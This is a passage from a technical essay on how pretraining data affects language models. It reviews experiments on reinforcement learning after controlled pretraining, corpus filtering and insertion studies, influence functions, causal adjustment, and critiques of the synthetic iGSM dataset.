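The largest gain was 42%. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. It probably means percentage points, because they call similar gains "points" in their appendix, and a 42% relative increase on a score near zero would be tiny.

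The gain on the longest problems is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can extend an ability. Those problems had more operations than any in pretraining or in the op 11 to 14 range, so the models had to apply what they had learned to longer chains of operations. The lack of a pass@128 gain on covered problems is much less informative, because pass@128 was already near 100%. Pass@1 rose on those problems, so the models became more reliable at solving them.

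The difficulty of the training problems matters because of how the algorithm, GRPO, learns. It samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward r with the others:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. If all the answers to a problem get the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. With six answers per problem, a model that is right 30% of the time produces a mix of right and wrong answers for 88% of problems. That share falls to 0.6% at a success rate of 0.1%, and to 6% at a success rate of 99%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that rewards stagnated during training on the easiest and the hardest ranges.

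### A new story and a middle stage

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a skill transfers to a new story. They pretrained models on zoo problems of all lengths and varied the small share of school problems, which all had op = 2. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with op from 2 to 20. The models did not transfer the skill to longer school problems when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but they did when the share was 1%, even at op = 20. The largest gain in pass@128 was 60%, again probably in percentage points.

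The 1% figure is approximate, because Zhang and colleagues changed the share in tenfold steps and the true requirement could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. The amount required also depends on what the examples contain. In another experiment, where the pretraining data included school problems of all lengths, a share of 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

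Transfer also depends on the reinforcement learning data. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, there was little transfer if school problems made up at most 1% of the reinforcement learning data. If they made up 10% of it, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

For the middle stage, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, with most of the data for both from op 11 to 14. They converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

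T = (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of samples, r is the number of answers per sample and L is the maximum length in tokens. With 102,400 samples, six answers and a length of 2,048, T is about 2.1 billion. The appendix reports a matching 2.1 billion tokens of mid-training, but the main text gives 1 billion. If the 1 billion figure is right, the arms did not have equal compute.

Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. Both methods may have scored well above zero, so the 10.8% could be either percentage points or a relative gain. The advantage also depended on the token budget, and at 8.4 billion tokens and above, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a related benefit in already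 pretrained models, where mid-training before reinforcement learning raised average pass@64 from 44.2% to 48.1%. Because that experiment did not control pretraining, it cannot show which earlier data the benefit depends on.

### Scaling both stages in chess

Chess provides human-generated data that a program can still check. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of online games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that rewarded a model only if every move was right. They removed every game that reached a position from the puzzle sets, so that the models would not see those positions during pretraining.

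Their main analysis uses 36 runs, which vary the number of pretraining tokens for models of four sizes. The fitted relation is:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, C is the reinforcement learning compute in arithmetic operations, and L is the pretraining loss. The function f gives the accuracy at C = 10²⁰. According to the fitted values, reducing the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises that accuracy from about 14% to 24%.

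The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it grows with the model's size N and the number of pretraining tokens T. In refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 points. Pretraining therefore affects both the accuracy a model reaches and how quickly it improves with more reinforcement learning.

When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was about 2 points. It rose to 4.8 points when they predicted the largest models from a relation fitted only to smaller ones, so predictions for much larger models would be risky. The relation also covers only the range before accuracy begins to level off.

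Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, which looks like greater reliability without new ability. The probabilities of individual moves changed in more varied ways. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a right move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These two effects can offset each other in pass@16. The right moves that rose into the top three were not necessarily new, since a move with a probability of 4% has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries.

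The fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell what pretraining supplied. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated continuations for the fine-tuning examples, and a checker such as a chess engine selected the best ones as answers. Before reinforcement learning began, a model with 20 million parameters had therefore learned from a larger model's output as well as from its own pretraining.

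Shen and colleagues then checked the pattern on mathematics. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher accuracy after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining predicted faster improvement. But all the checkpoints came from one main run, so loss and the number of tokens changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They also measured only pass@1, so the results don't address whether reinforcement learning created new abilities.

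### Models trained on open text

Other work from 2026 uses known natural text but tests related questions rather than repeating the three-stage study. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from an open collection and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The same algorithm can therefore appear to expand a model's abilities or only to make them more reliable, depending on the training that preceded it.

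The figures for the earliest checkpoints are probably too favourable, because some seeds failed to improve there and Bansal and colleagues report only the runs with non-trivial performance.

In one study, adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to pretraining increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on harder problems. A model with four times as many parameters was more accurate but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. This suggests that the content of the corpus affects the gain, but the added text also made the corpus 20% larger. Training another model with 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text instead would show whether the increase came from the content or the size.

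To identify which part of the corpus matters, an experimenter has to vary one property of the data used before reinforcement learning, then apply the same reinforcement learning to each resulting model. Experiments on OLMo-2 by Mao and colleagues showed that knowing what the corpus contains is not enough.

### Why a gain has no single share for each stage

Even a perfectly controlled experiment may not show how much of an ability came from each stage. Suppose an experimenter trains four groups of models, with and without simple school problems in pretraining and with and without reinforcement learning. The table shows invented pass@128 scores on long school problems.

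| Pretraining | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without school problems | 0% | 5% |
| With simple school problems | 15% | 75% |

The two changes together add 75 points. If the experimenter counts the school problems first, they add 15 points and reinforcement learning adds the other 60, or 80% of the total. If reinforcement learning comes first in the calculation, it adds only 5 points, or 7%, and the school problems add 70. Both calculations are correct. They differ because most of the gain requires both changes:

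interaction = (75 − 15) − (5 − 0) = 55 points

The experiment identifies the effect of reinforcement learning for each kind of pretraining, which is 5 points in one row and 60 in the other. Averaging the two calculations would credit reinforcement learning with 32.5 points and pretraining with 42.5, but this is only a way of dividing the interaction between them.

Covering harder problems more thoroughly in pretraining can also reduce the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pretraining and gave every model the same reinforcement learning. The gain on problems requiring 15 to 20 operations was largest, at more than 22 points, when harder problems made up 20% of the pretraining data. It was smaller when pretraining covered them more thoroughly. A finding that reinforcement learning adds a lot, or very little, therefore applies only to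 models with similar pretraining.

Models with the same accuracy before reinforcement learning can also gain different amounts from it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on arithmetic problems with symbols in place of numbers. One version learned to work forwards from the start of a problem, another to work backwards from the end, and a third to use both methods. All three solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%. The version with both methods reached at least 95% by learning which method suited which problem.

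Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge. Their experiment controls the fine-tuning data but not Qwen's pretraining. They also used LoRA and only 1,024 problems for reinforcement learning, so longer or broader training might have produced new methods. When they made one type of problem more common during reinforcement learning, the method suited to it became more common in the same proportion. They suggest that this kind of selection may also explain why models backtrack more often after reinforcement learning.

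An experimenter could test this for error correction by pretraining models with and without text containing corrections, as in the experiment proposed for fine-tuning, but using reinforcement learning as the final stage. If only the models pretrained on corrections learned to correct more errors, reinforcement learning would depend on that text. If both groups improved equally, the text would be unnecessary, at least for that task.

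## Editing natural text instead of replacing it

To test whether a model needs written corrections in its pretraining data, an experimenter can also delete the corrections from an ordinary corpus and retrain the model on the rest. The remaining text stays as people wrote it, so it keeps the variety that a generated corpus lacks. But nobody has labeled what each sentence contains, so the experimenter has to find the corrections first and will miss some.

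### How to edit a corpus

Nadkarni and colleagues present their retraining experiments on OLMo 2 as an example of a general recipe. With a matched control added, it has six steps:

1. Define the property of the text and the behaviour it might cause, and choose test items on which the model shows that behaviour.
2. Find the documents that have the property.
3. Delete them, or change them just enough to remove the property.
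4. Remove an equal amount of matched text from a second copy of the corpus.
5. Retrain on both copies.
6. Check whether the behaviour changed more in the first model than in the second.

If the developer has published checkpoints, the optimiser's state at each one and the order of the data, the experimenter can return to a checkpoint and repeat only the training after it. The edit can also be very small. To study gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues kept the documents that mention certain professions and swapped the gender of the pronouns in them. Unlike deleting the documents, this leaves the length and subject of the text almost unchanged.

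The choice of test items matters because a model cannot lose a behaviour it never had. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 7,731 facts. Only 601 of these facts had their two names appear together more than ten times in the study's sample of 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The researchers therefore analysed only facts with enough support in the corpus.

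Finding the documents is harder. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models, for the false claim that "lung cancer causes smoking". Those exact words occur 99 times, and the true statement occurs 13,652 times. A looser search for the same words in the same order, which catches some rewordings, also returned the true statement that "the causes of lung cancer can be smoking". A researcher who deleted everything the looser search found would remove correct statements along with the errors, and could not tell which deletion had changed the model.

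### A rare construction

Researchers have developed this method furthest for grammar, partly because a construction is easier to find in text than an idea. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, occurring in about 0.02% of its sentences. Then they trained models on the corpus with and without those sentences.

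The test had 2,027 phrases that did not occur in the training text. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Averaged over three seeds, the models passed 70% of the items when the corpus contained the construction and 47% when it did not. A model that scored the five phrases at random would pass 20% of the time, so even 47% is far above chance. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, but that figure treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses, although the correct phrase takes part in all of them.

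To test whether a model would learn any word order this well from so few examples, Misra and Mahowald replaced the real phrases with the same words in an order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that corpus scored 37% on a matching test of the invented order and 43% on the real construction. Even after seeing examples of the invented order, they did worse on it than the other models did on the real construction without seeing any examples of it. Something in the rest of the corpus must therefore support "a beautiful five days".

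To find out what else in the training data helped the models learn the construction, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions, and repeated other sentences to keep the number of tokens equal. When they removed sentences that treat a measurement as singular ("a few days is all we need"), the models rated unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a much larger random set of sentences had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although they look more like the construction than "a few days" does. This shows that an experimenter's intuition about which text matters can be wrong. The experiment could also only test the four sources its designers had thought of.

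### An imperfect filter

The 47% might also come from examples that the search missed. The search had found 17 of the 18 examples in the last sample that Misra and Mahowald checked by hand. If it missed one in 18 throughout, about 144 examples stayed in the corpus. To be safe, they assumed 300 and tested the effect of that many. They replaced 300 of the real phrases with phrases in an invented order, as if they had tried to filter out that order and missed 300 cases. The results hardly changed, so they concluded that an imperfect filter did not explain the 47%.

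This is a good check, and few filtering studies have one, but a sample of 18 is too small to estimate the miss rate well. A search that misses 15% of examples would still miss at most one of the 18 about 22% of the time, and would have left some 430 phrases in the corpus. Leftover examples of the real construction may also teach a model more than examples of an invented order do, because the rest of English supports the real one. An experimenter could test this by putting known numbers of the real phrases back, say 150, 300 and 600. If accuracy barely changes over that range, a few hundred missed examples have little effect.

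### Indirect evidence from the whole corpus

In earlier work, Patil and colleagues removed the sentences that directly contain each of 15 grammatical phenomena, generally with modest effects on accuracy. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, calls this method filtered corpus training and concludes that models can generalise from indirect evidence. In their Wikipedia experiment, Dai and colleagues searched for that evidence without guessing what it would be. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining, to find 60,000 helpful sentences for each of the same 15 phenomena, and then removed them.

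Removing these sentences did more harm than the matched random removal for every phenomenon and in all five pairs of models. The additional loss, averaged over the five, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. For five of the phenomena, the corpus also had at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, so Dai and colleagues could remove the same number of those instead:

| Phenomenon | Random sentences removed | Direct evidence removed | Indirect evidence removed |
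|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects | 93.1% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 76.5% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Agreement across a phrase ("a sketch of lights doesn't") | 90.1% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Passives | 86.6% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| Quantifiers such as "more than" and "at least" | 72.5% | 71.3% | 40.1% |

The table shows that a model may lose little when a filter removes many examples of the thing under study. It does not show that direct evidence matters less than indirect evidence, because the direct sentences were a random sample of between 13% and 87% of those available, whereas the indirect ones were the most influential in the corpus.

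Much of the indirect evidence resembles the phenomenon. Where a comparison was possible, this evidence met a median of 4.7 times as many of the filter's structural conditions as random sentences did. For reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", whose subject contains another noun but no relative clause.

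Some of the evidence counts as indirect only because of how the filter works. The filter for agreement between determiners and nouns looks only for nouns on a list of 450 words. "Products" isn't on the list, so "those products" counts as indirect evidence, although most people would call it an example of this agreement. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from such sentences. The test sentences also come from a few templates with a small vocabulary, and removing 60,000 sentences may have damaged the models' handling of those templates more than their knowledge of grammar.

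### Inserting invented words

Adding text to a natural corpus avoids the problem of missed examples, provided that what is added cannot have been there before. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, invented words and inserted sentences about them into 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence appeared between 0 and 100 times. They covered seven phenomena and inserted three kinds of evidence. To teach a model that a "wug" is female, for example, they used sentences like these:

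| Evidence | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | wug has devoted herself |
| Same structure, other words | wug is painting herself |
| Different structure | wug judges her work |

The test checked whether the model preferred "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". Models learned from direct evidence, but the amount they needed varied by phenomenon. For some phenomena, they learned nothing from sentences with the same structure but different words. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

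This seems to contradict the removal studies, in which indirect evidence mattered a great deal. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether models trained on filtered text had generalised at all, or whether leftover patterns of neighbouring words had kept their accuracy somewhat above chance. Longer patterns could explain the result for "a beautiful five days", but very short ones can't, because models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it passed none of the items.

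The studies also addressed different questions. Misra and Mahowald, and Dai and colleagues, tested whether a model can learn a construction made of familiar words from tens of thousands of related sentences. Oba and colleagues tested whether it can learn a property of one new word from at most 100 repetitions of a sentence. A behaviour can depend on a large body of evidence even if no small part of that evidence is enough to produce it. Some of the inserted evidence was also weak. In "wug judges her work", "her" could refer to someone else, so even a careful reader would not be sure that the wug is female. In the direct condition, the inserted sentence is identical to the correct test sentence, so the model only needs to memorise it to succeed.

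Repeating the insertion study with several thousand related sentences instead of 100, covering many invented words, would test whether the amount of evidence explains the difference. Feng and colleagues inserted up to 1,000 mentions of invented causes and effects, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", into natural documents and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on them with LoRA. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of mentions. But these mentions stated each relation directly, and the study did not cover indirect statements.

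### What a filter shows about the cause of an error

Suppose a researcher filters solved problems about dozens out of a corpus, and the retrained model makes Bruno's mistake as often as before. The deleted problems may not have contributed to the mistake. But the filter may also have missed problems that say "12-pack" instead of "dozen", or the model may have learned the same mistake from recipes and shopping lists. An error that persists after filtering is therefore only weak evidence against the suspected cause, unless the researcher has measured what the filter misses and has also removed related text.

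A drop in the error rate is more informative, but it can still be attributed to the wrong property. Suppose the rate falls from 10% to 4% when the researcher deletes the problems containing "a dozen", but stays at 10% when the researcher deletes matched problems instead. Something in the "dozen" problems contributed to the error, but it could be the word itself or another property that most of them share, such as being about buying things. To find out, the researcher can put the problems back with "12" in place of "a dozen" and train again. If the error rate stays at 4%, the wording was responsible. If it returns to 10%, the cause was something else the problems have in common.

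### Influence functions

Every such test requires another training run. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Estimating the influence of all 2.4 million sentences on all 15 phenomena took 190 hours on less powerful GPUs.

Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a test example q would rise if the experimenter removed a training example z and retrained:

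estimated rise in loss = (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which lists how much the loss changes for a small change in each weight. ∇L(q) is the same for the test example q. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse converts the gradient on z into the change in the weights from removing z, which is largest in directions where the loss is flat. A positive result means that z helps the model with q.

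The calculation is easy to follow for a model that consists of one number, θ. Suppose it has 100 training values, of which 50 are 0 and 50 are 20, and its loss on a value x is (θ − x)²/2. Training sets θ to the average, 10, and the loss on a test value of 12 is 2. To estimate the effect of removing one of the 20s, we use the gradient for that value, 10 − 20 = −10, the gradient for the test value, 10 − 12 = −2, and H, which is 1. The estimated increase in loss is (−2) × (−10) / 100 = 0.2. Actual retraining moves θ to about 9.9 and raises the loss by 0.207, close to the estimate.

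The formula is much less accurate for groups. Adding up the estimates for all 50 of the 20s gives a predicted rise in loss of 10, but actually removing them lowers θ to 0 and raises the loss by 70. The formula assumes that removing data barely changes the model, which is plausible for one sentence but not for every sentence of a kind.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards from there in every direction, and that retraining on the same data would give the same model. Language models usually meet none of these conditions. Developers stop training before the minimum, the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, and a different seed gives a different model. Adding a small constant to the Hessian makes it invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this changes what the score estimates. For this reason,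 Dai and colleagues interpret their scores as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a prediction of what retraining would do.

The full Hessian is also too large to compute, so researchers have to approximate it. For a model with 67 million weights, it has about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Accuracy has no useful gradient because it jumps from wrong to right, so Dai and colleagues measured the outcome with a smooth substitute, −log σ(m), where m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This measure gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

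### A test against controlled retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find training sentences with the property that a model needed to answer a test item correctly. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with the full corpus and once without the sentences that contained a given property. Removing sentences with words like "any" and "anymore", for example, lowered accuracy on those words from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the property. They compared three approximations of influence functions, and the table shows the highest share that any of them reached.

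| Property | Share of the ten most influential sentences |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| "Any", "anymore" and similar words; order of question words | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, the approximation that models the Hessian most closely, did best on grammar, while TrackStar did best on facts. Ignoring the curvature gave the worst results throughout. A plain search by word overlap always found sentences with reflexive pronouns, probably because the right and wrong versions of a test sentence differ only in words such as "himself" and "herself".

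A low share can occur even when the method works. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could still help a model with "The boy hurt himself", and most of the other influential sentences for grammar were related to the phenomenon in this way. The retraining by Dai and colleagues supports this reading. Direct evidence made up a median of only 5.7% of their 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, and removing the indirect evidence still did clear harm. Other results look like side effects of the method. For Wikipedia facts, 22% of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a rescaling of the scores that gives a single name more weight in a short text.

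The facts also show how an average can hide the effect of a filter. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences containing both names from a learned fact, and often those that mentioned only the rarer name. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the openly licensed text and 3.2 with Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the model trained on the full text correctly answered about 660 of 3,221 facts (20.5%). The model trained on the filtered text got 261 of those wrong (40%). The average fell so little because the filtered model also got about 160 facts right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some of these gains arose because the filter had removed a competing answer. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone from much of the text, the model could more easily give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

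Chance could account for part of both numbers. Each condition had only one training run, the two runs saw their data in different orders, and a fact counted as known only if the model got it right in three different wordings. Some borderline facts would count as known in one of any two runs but not the other. Training a third model with an equal number of random sentences removed would show how many of the 261 losses were due to the filter. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study by Cohen and colleagues (2026), who suppressed fact learning by anonymizing the names in the training text, which leaves the sentences in place.

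For a study of errors, influence functions are most useful for choosing which training text to remove. They can point to text that nobody would have suspected, but researchers still have to train a model without it to find out whether it affects the errors.

### Adjusting counts when nobody can retrain

If retraining is impossible, a researcher can compare cases that already exist and adjust for their differences. Elazar and colleagues did this for BERT's factual answers, using their causal graph of the relevant influences. If Z stands for the confounders of X and the answer, the effect of setting X to a value x follows from the backdoor formula:

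P(answer | do(X = x)) = Σ P(answer | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sum runs over all values z. "Do" means that somebody sets X rather than observing it. In the earlier example of twenty models, X was the number of written corrections and Z was the amount of forum mathematics. Half of the models had trained on a lot of forum mathematics, so the formula gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% both for models with many corrections and for models with few, which removes the false effect of 18 points.

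Elazar and colleagues estimated the effects of three shortcuts on BERT-base's answers. The effect was 18.54 points for the word that most often occurs with the subject, 12.42 points for the word that most often completes a phrase such as "is the capital of", and 2.95 points for having seen the exact sentence. All three estimates depend on the assumption that the graph leaves out no confounder.

In web text, an effect that seems to come from how often a statement occurs may have other causes. A popular misconception appears in sentences that state it and also in jokes, questions and arguments that take it for granted. Its popularity increases both kinds of text, so an analysis that counts only the statements would attribute the effect of both to the statements. Websites also copy from one another, so a frequent statement may come from a few widely copied pages that differ from the rest in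 other ways. The method requires no training, but it does need the training corpus. The data behind the original RoBERTa model was not public, so Elazar and colleagues had to train their own version before they could analyse it.

Adjusting for a variable in the graph can still leave confounding if the variable is measured coarsely. To estimate the 18.54 points, Elazar and colleagues compared the two words that occur most often with a subject, and adjusted for how often each occurred with that subject. They sorted these counts into five groups, with everything above 1,000 in the top group. "Paris" occurs with "France" 31,535 times and with "Germany" 3,042 times, so the adjustment treats the two counts as equal even though one is about ten times the other.

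A sensitivity analysis, which Elazar and colleagues left for future work, calculates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to produce the whole 18.54-point estimate. By the same arithmetic as for the twenty models, a confounder that makes an answer 30 percentage points more likely would have to be 62 points more common among the most frequent words than among the runners-up. That difference is large, but not impossible for something like fame.

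## Whether results from synthetic data hold for models trained on natural text

Careful control can show whether an effect is real in a synthetic setting such as iGSM, but not whether it would also occur in a model trained on natural text. Running a thousand more seeds would give a more precise estimate of how much retry data helps on iGSM, but it wouldn't show whether retry data helps a model trained on forum threads and textbooks. An experiment that edits a web corpus avoids this problem because it measures the effect in the kind of text the claim is about.

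In the retry experiments, every model trained only on iGSM problems. If the models also trained on web text, the same corrections might help less, because web text already includes some corrections. They might also do harm if the model learned to cancel correct steps.

### Davis's objections to iGSM

*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), makes the best-argued case against generalising from iGSM. Davis reviewed the first iGSM paper before Ye and colleagues published their retry-data paper, but most of his objections concern the corpus and so apply to both papers.

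Davis objects that every statement in a problem follows the same basic sentence template. Ye and colleagues call the data highly diverse because problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates. That is only about 4.5 options per operation (Davis gives 3.9), whereas he estimates that there are more than 10⁵⁰ meaningful 15-word English sentences. He is right that the language is not diverse. This does not weaken the argument about memorisation, which rests on the number of solution templates, but it does undermine claims that a skill would carry over to other wording. Even within synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues' models failed to extend a skill from zoo problems to long school problems when pretraining had included no school problems.

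Davis also calls the problems nonsense, with phrases such as "each The Fresh Market's Ice Cream". Keeping common knowledge out of the problems justifies odd relations but not bad grammar. The objection mainly weakens claims about ordinary school problems. In a GSM8K problem he cites, a farmer sells some of her milk, and the solver has to know that she then has less milk and more money. Models trained on iGSM never practise this kind of inference. However, starting a step before its inputs are ready is a mistake about order, which a model could also make in a problem with a sensible story.

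iGSM also does its arithmetic modulo 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. Davis points out that numbers in modular arithmetic have no order that works with addition in the usual way. This matters for error correction because no value can be too large. In ordinary arithmetic, a person might notice that 42 is too many pens for two and a half dozen, since even three dozen is only 36. iGSM problems have no such clues, so they can't be used to test whether a model learns to catch implausible values. Repeating the experiments modulo 2003 doesn't solve this problem, because the arithmetic is still modular. Davis suggests first choosing a plausible value for every quantity, for example between 1 and 50, and then writing relations that fit.

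Davis is unimpressed that the models solve longer problems than they were trained on, since the test problems differ from the training problems only in length. This similarity weakens the claim that the models generalise broadly, but it is useful for studying errors. If the long problems also used new vocabulary, researchers could not tell whether the length or the vocabulary caused the additional errors.

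His last objection is that the trained system is not a language model. It has learned a few hundred words and about half a dozen sentence structures, and he considers it hardly closer to GPT-2 than the 1990s models that predicted each word from the few before it. This is a serious problem for claims about what fine-tuning can add after pretraining. A model trained only on error-free arithmetic may be unable to learn correction from LoRA, while a model trained on millions of arguments and errata may need only a few examples. Knowing all of the training data answers his objection only for claims about how a transformer learns from that data.

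The general reply to Davis is that the data is meant for finding principles, not building products. Allen-Zhu, one of the creators of iGSM, compares his synthetic tasks to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics, which remove confounding factors. The comparison is limited because physicists know how friction behaves and can add it back into a calculation, but no comparable law describes what happens when web text is added to iGSM.

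Davis anticipates the reply and asks why, in that case, the researchers used word problems instead of equations modulo 23. Part of the answer is that iGSM requires some knowledge that equations don't, such as that a school daypack is a backpack. Repeating the retry experiment with the same dependency graphs written as equations would test whether this knowledge matters. If retry data helped just as much, the stories would contribute nothing to the result, and Davis's description of the work as a study of arithmetic constraints would be fair.

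### Existence claims and general claims

Davis concedes that if the iGSM model does something, a large language model might be able to do it too. This is an existence claim, so one example is enough to support it, however unnatural the data is.

Existence claims are most useful as counterexamples. Ye and colleagues' models made reasoning errors after training only on correct solutions, which disproves the claim that models make such errors only when their training text contains them. Similarly, the models trained on retry data learned to cancel wrong steps through ordinary next-token prediction, so a transformer can learn to do this without a special training method.

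A single exception refutes a claim about what models in general need or cannot do. Ye and colleagues make such a claim when they conclude that a model cannot acquire error correction through LoRA. Tsui's LoRA run is an exception in the sense that matters most to developers, because a small update made Llama start correcting errors, though it may only have brought out a skill that Llama already had.

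Negative results also depend on the amount of training. Allen-Zhu warns that an architecture that fails one of his synthetic tasks may only be slow to learn it. When he measures how many facts a model can store, he shows it each invented biography 100 times, because the differences between architectures shrink at 1,000 repetitions. A claim that models cannot learn something from synthetic data should therefore include results from much longer training.

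A well-supported result can have more than one explanation. Davis accepts that the iGSM models almost never compute unnecessary quantities, and argues that they must therefore have worked out the whole solution before writing it. The shortcut that Puduppully and colleagues found would produce the same behaviour. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't show which mechanism the models use, and whether it will occur with other data depends on that mechanism.

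### Canon layers as a test of transfer

Allen-Zhu has tested whether some predictions from synthetic tasks hold in ordinary pretraining. The predictions concern Canon layers, which give each token a weighted sum of its own representation and those of the three tokens before it. In one synthetic task, the model reads a shuffled list of links such as A → B and must output the item k links after a given one, without writing intermediate steps. Canon layers let small Transformers follow chains two to four times as long. They also helped three linear models, gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2, which keep a fixed-size memory of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

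In the 2025 paper, Allen-Zhu checked the predictions with models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the follow-up, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, using improved versions of GLA and GDN.

| Prediction from synthetic tasks | 100 billion tokens | 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Gain of 0.8 to 1.5 points on the average of 13 benchmarks |
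| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN | Matched, but within the noise | Within 0.3 points on the same average |
| Canon layers help GLA most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | True of training loss, but not always of benchmarks |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the text they are given | Gap visible | Gap remains at 8 billion parameters |
| Linear models learn to follow chains of links more slowly | All models near guessing | Nearly all models near guessing |

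The first row shows how a test can miss a real effect. In the smaller experiment, the gain was hidden by variation between seeds, which reached 9 points on one text-generation test. A researcher who had stopped there could have reported that the synthetic result did not transfer. The follow-up used at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, so Allen-Zhu can't say which change made the gain visible.

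The prediction about which models benefit most was only partly right. Canon layers lowered the training loss most for GLA and least for Mamba2 at every size. But at 3 billion parameters, Mamba2's benchmark average rose by 1.2 points, as much as GLA's and more than GDN's, which rose by 0.5.

The 2025 paper concluded from the synthetic tasks that adding Canon layers to linear models "never hurts", but this did not hold in the follow-up. The Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 43.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with Canon layers and 45.4% without them. The version with Canon layers stayed 2 to 3 points behind throughout the second half of training, so an unlucky final checkpoint cannot explain the gap.

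The last row is inconclusive because the scores are too close to chance to distinguish the models. It also shows that even if an architecture can learn a skill from examples, ordinary text may not supply enough of them. Small Transformers with Canon layers learned to follow chains of up to 16 links when their training data was full of such chains. After a trillion tokens of mostly natural text, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers got only about 50% on chains of two links, where guessing gives 33.3%.

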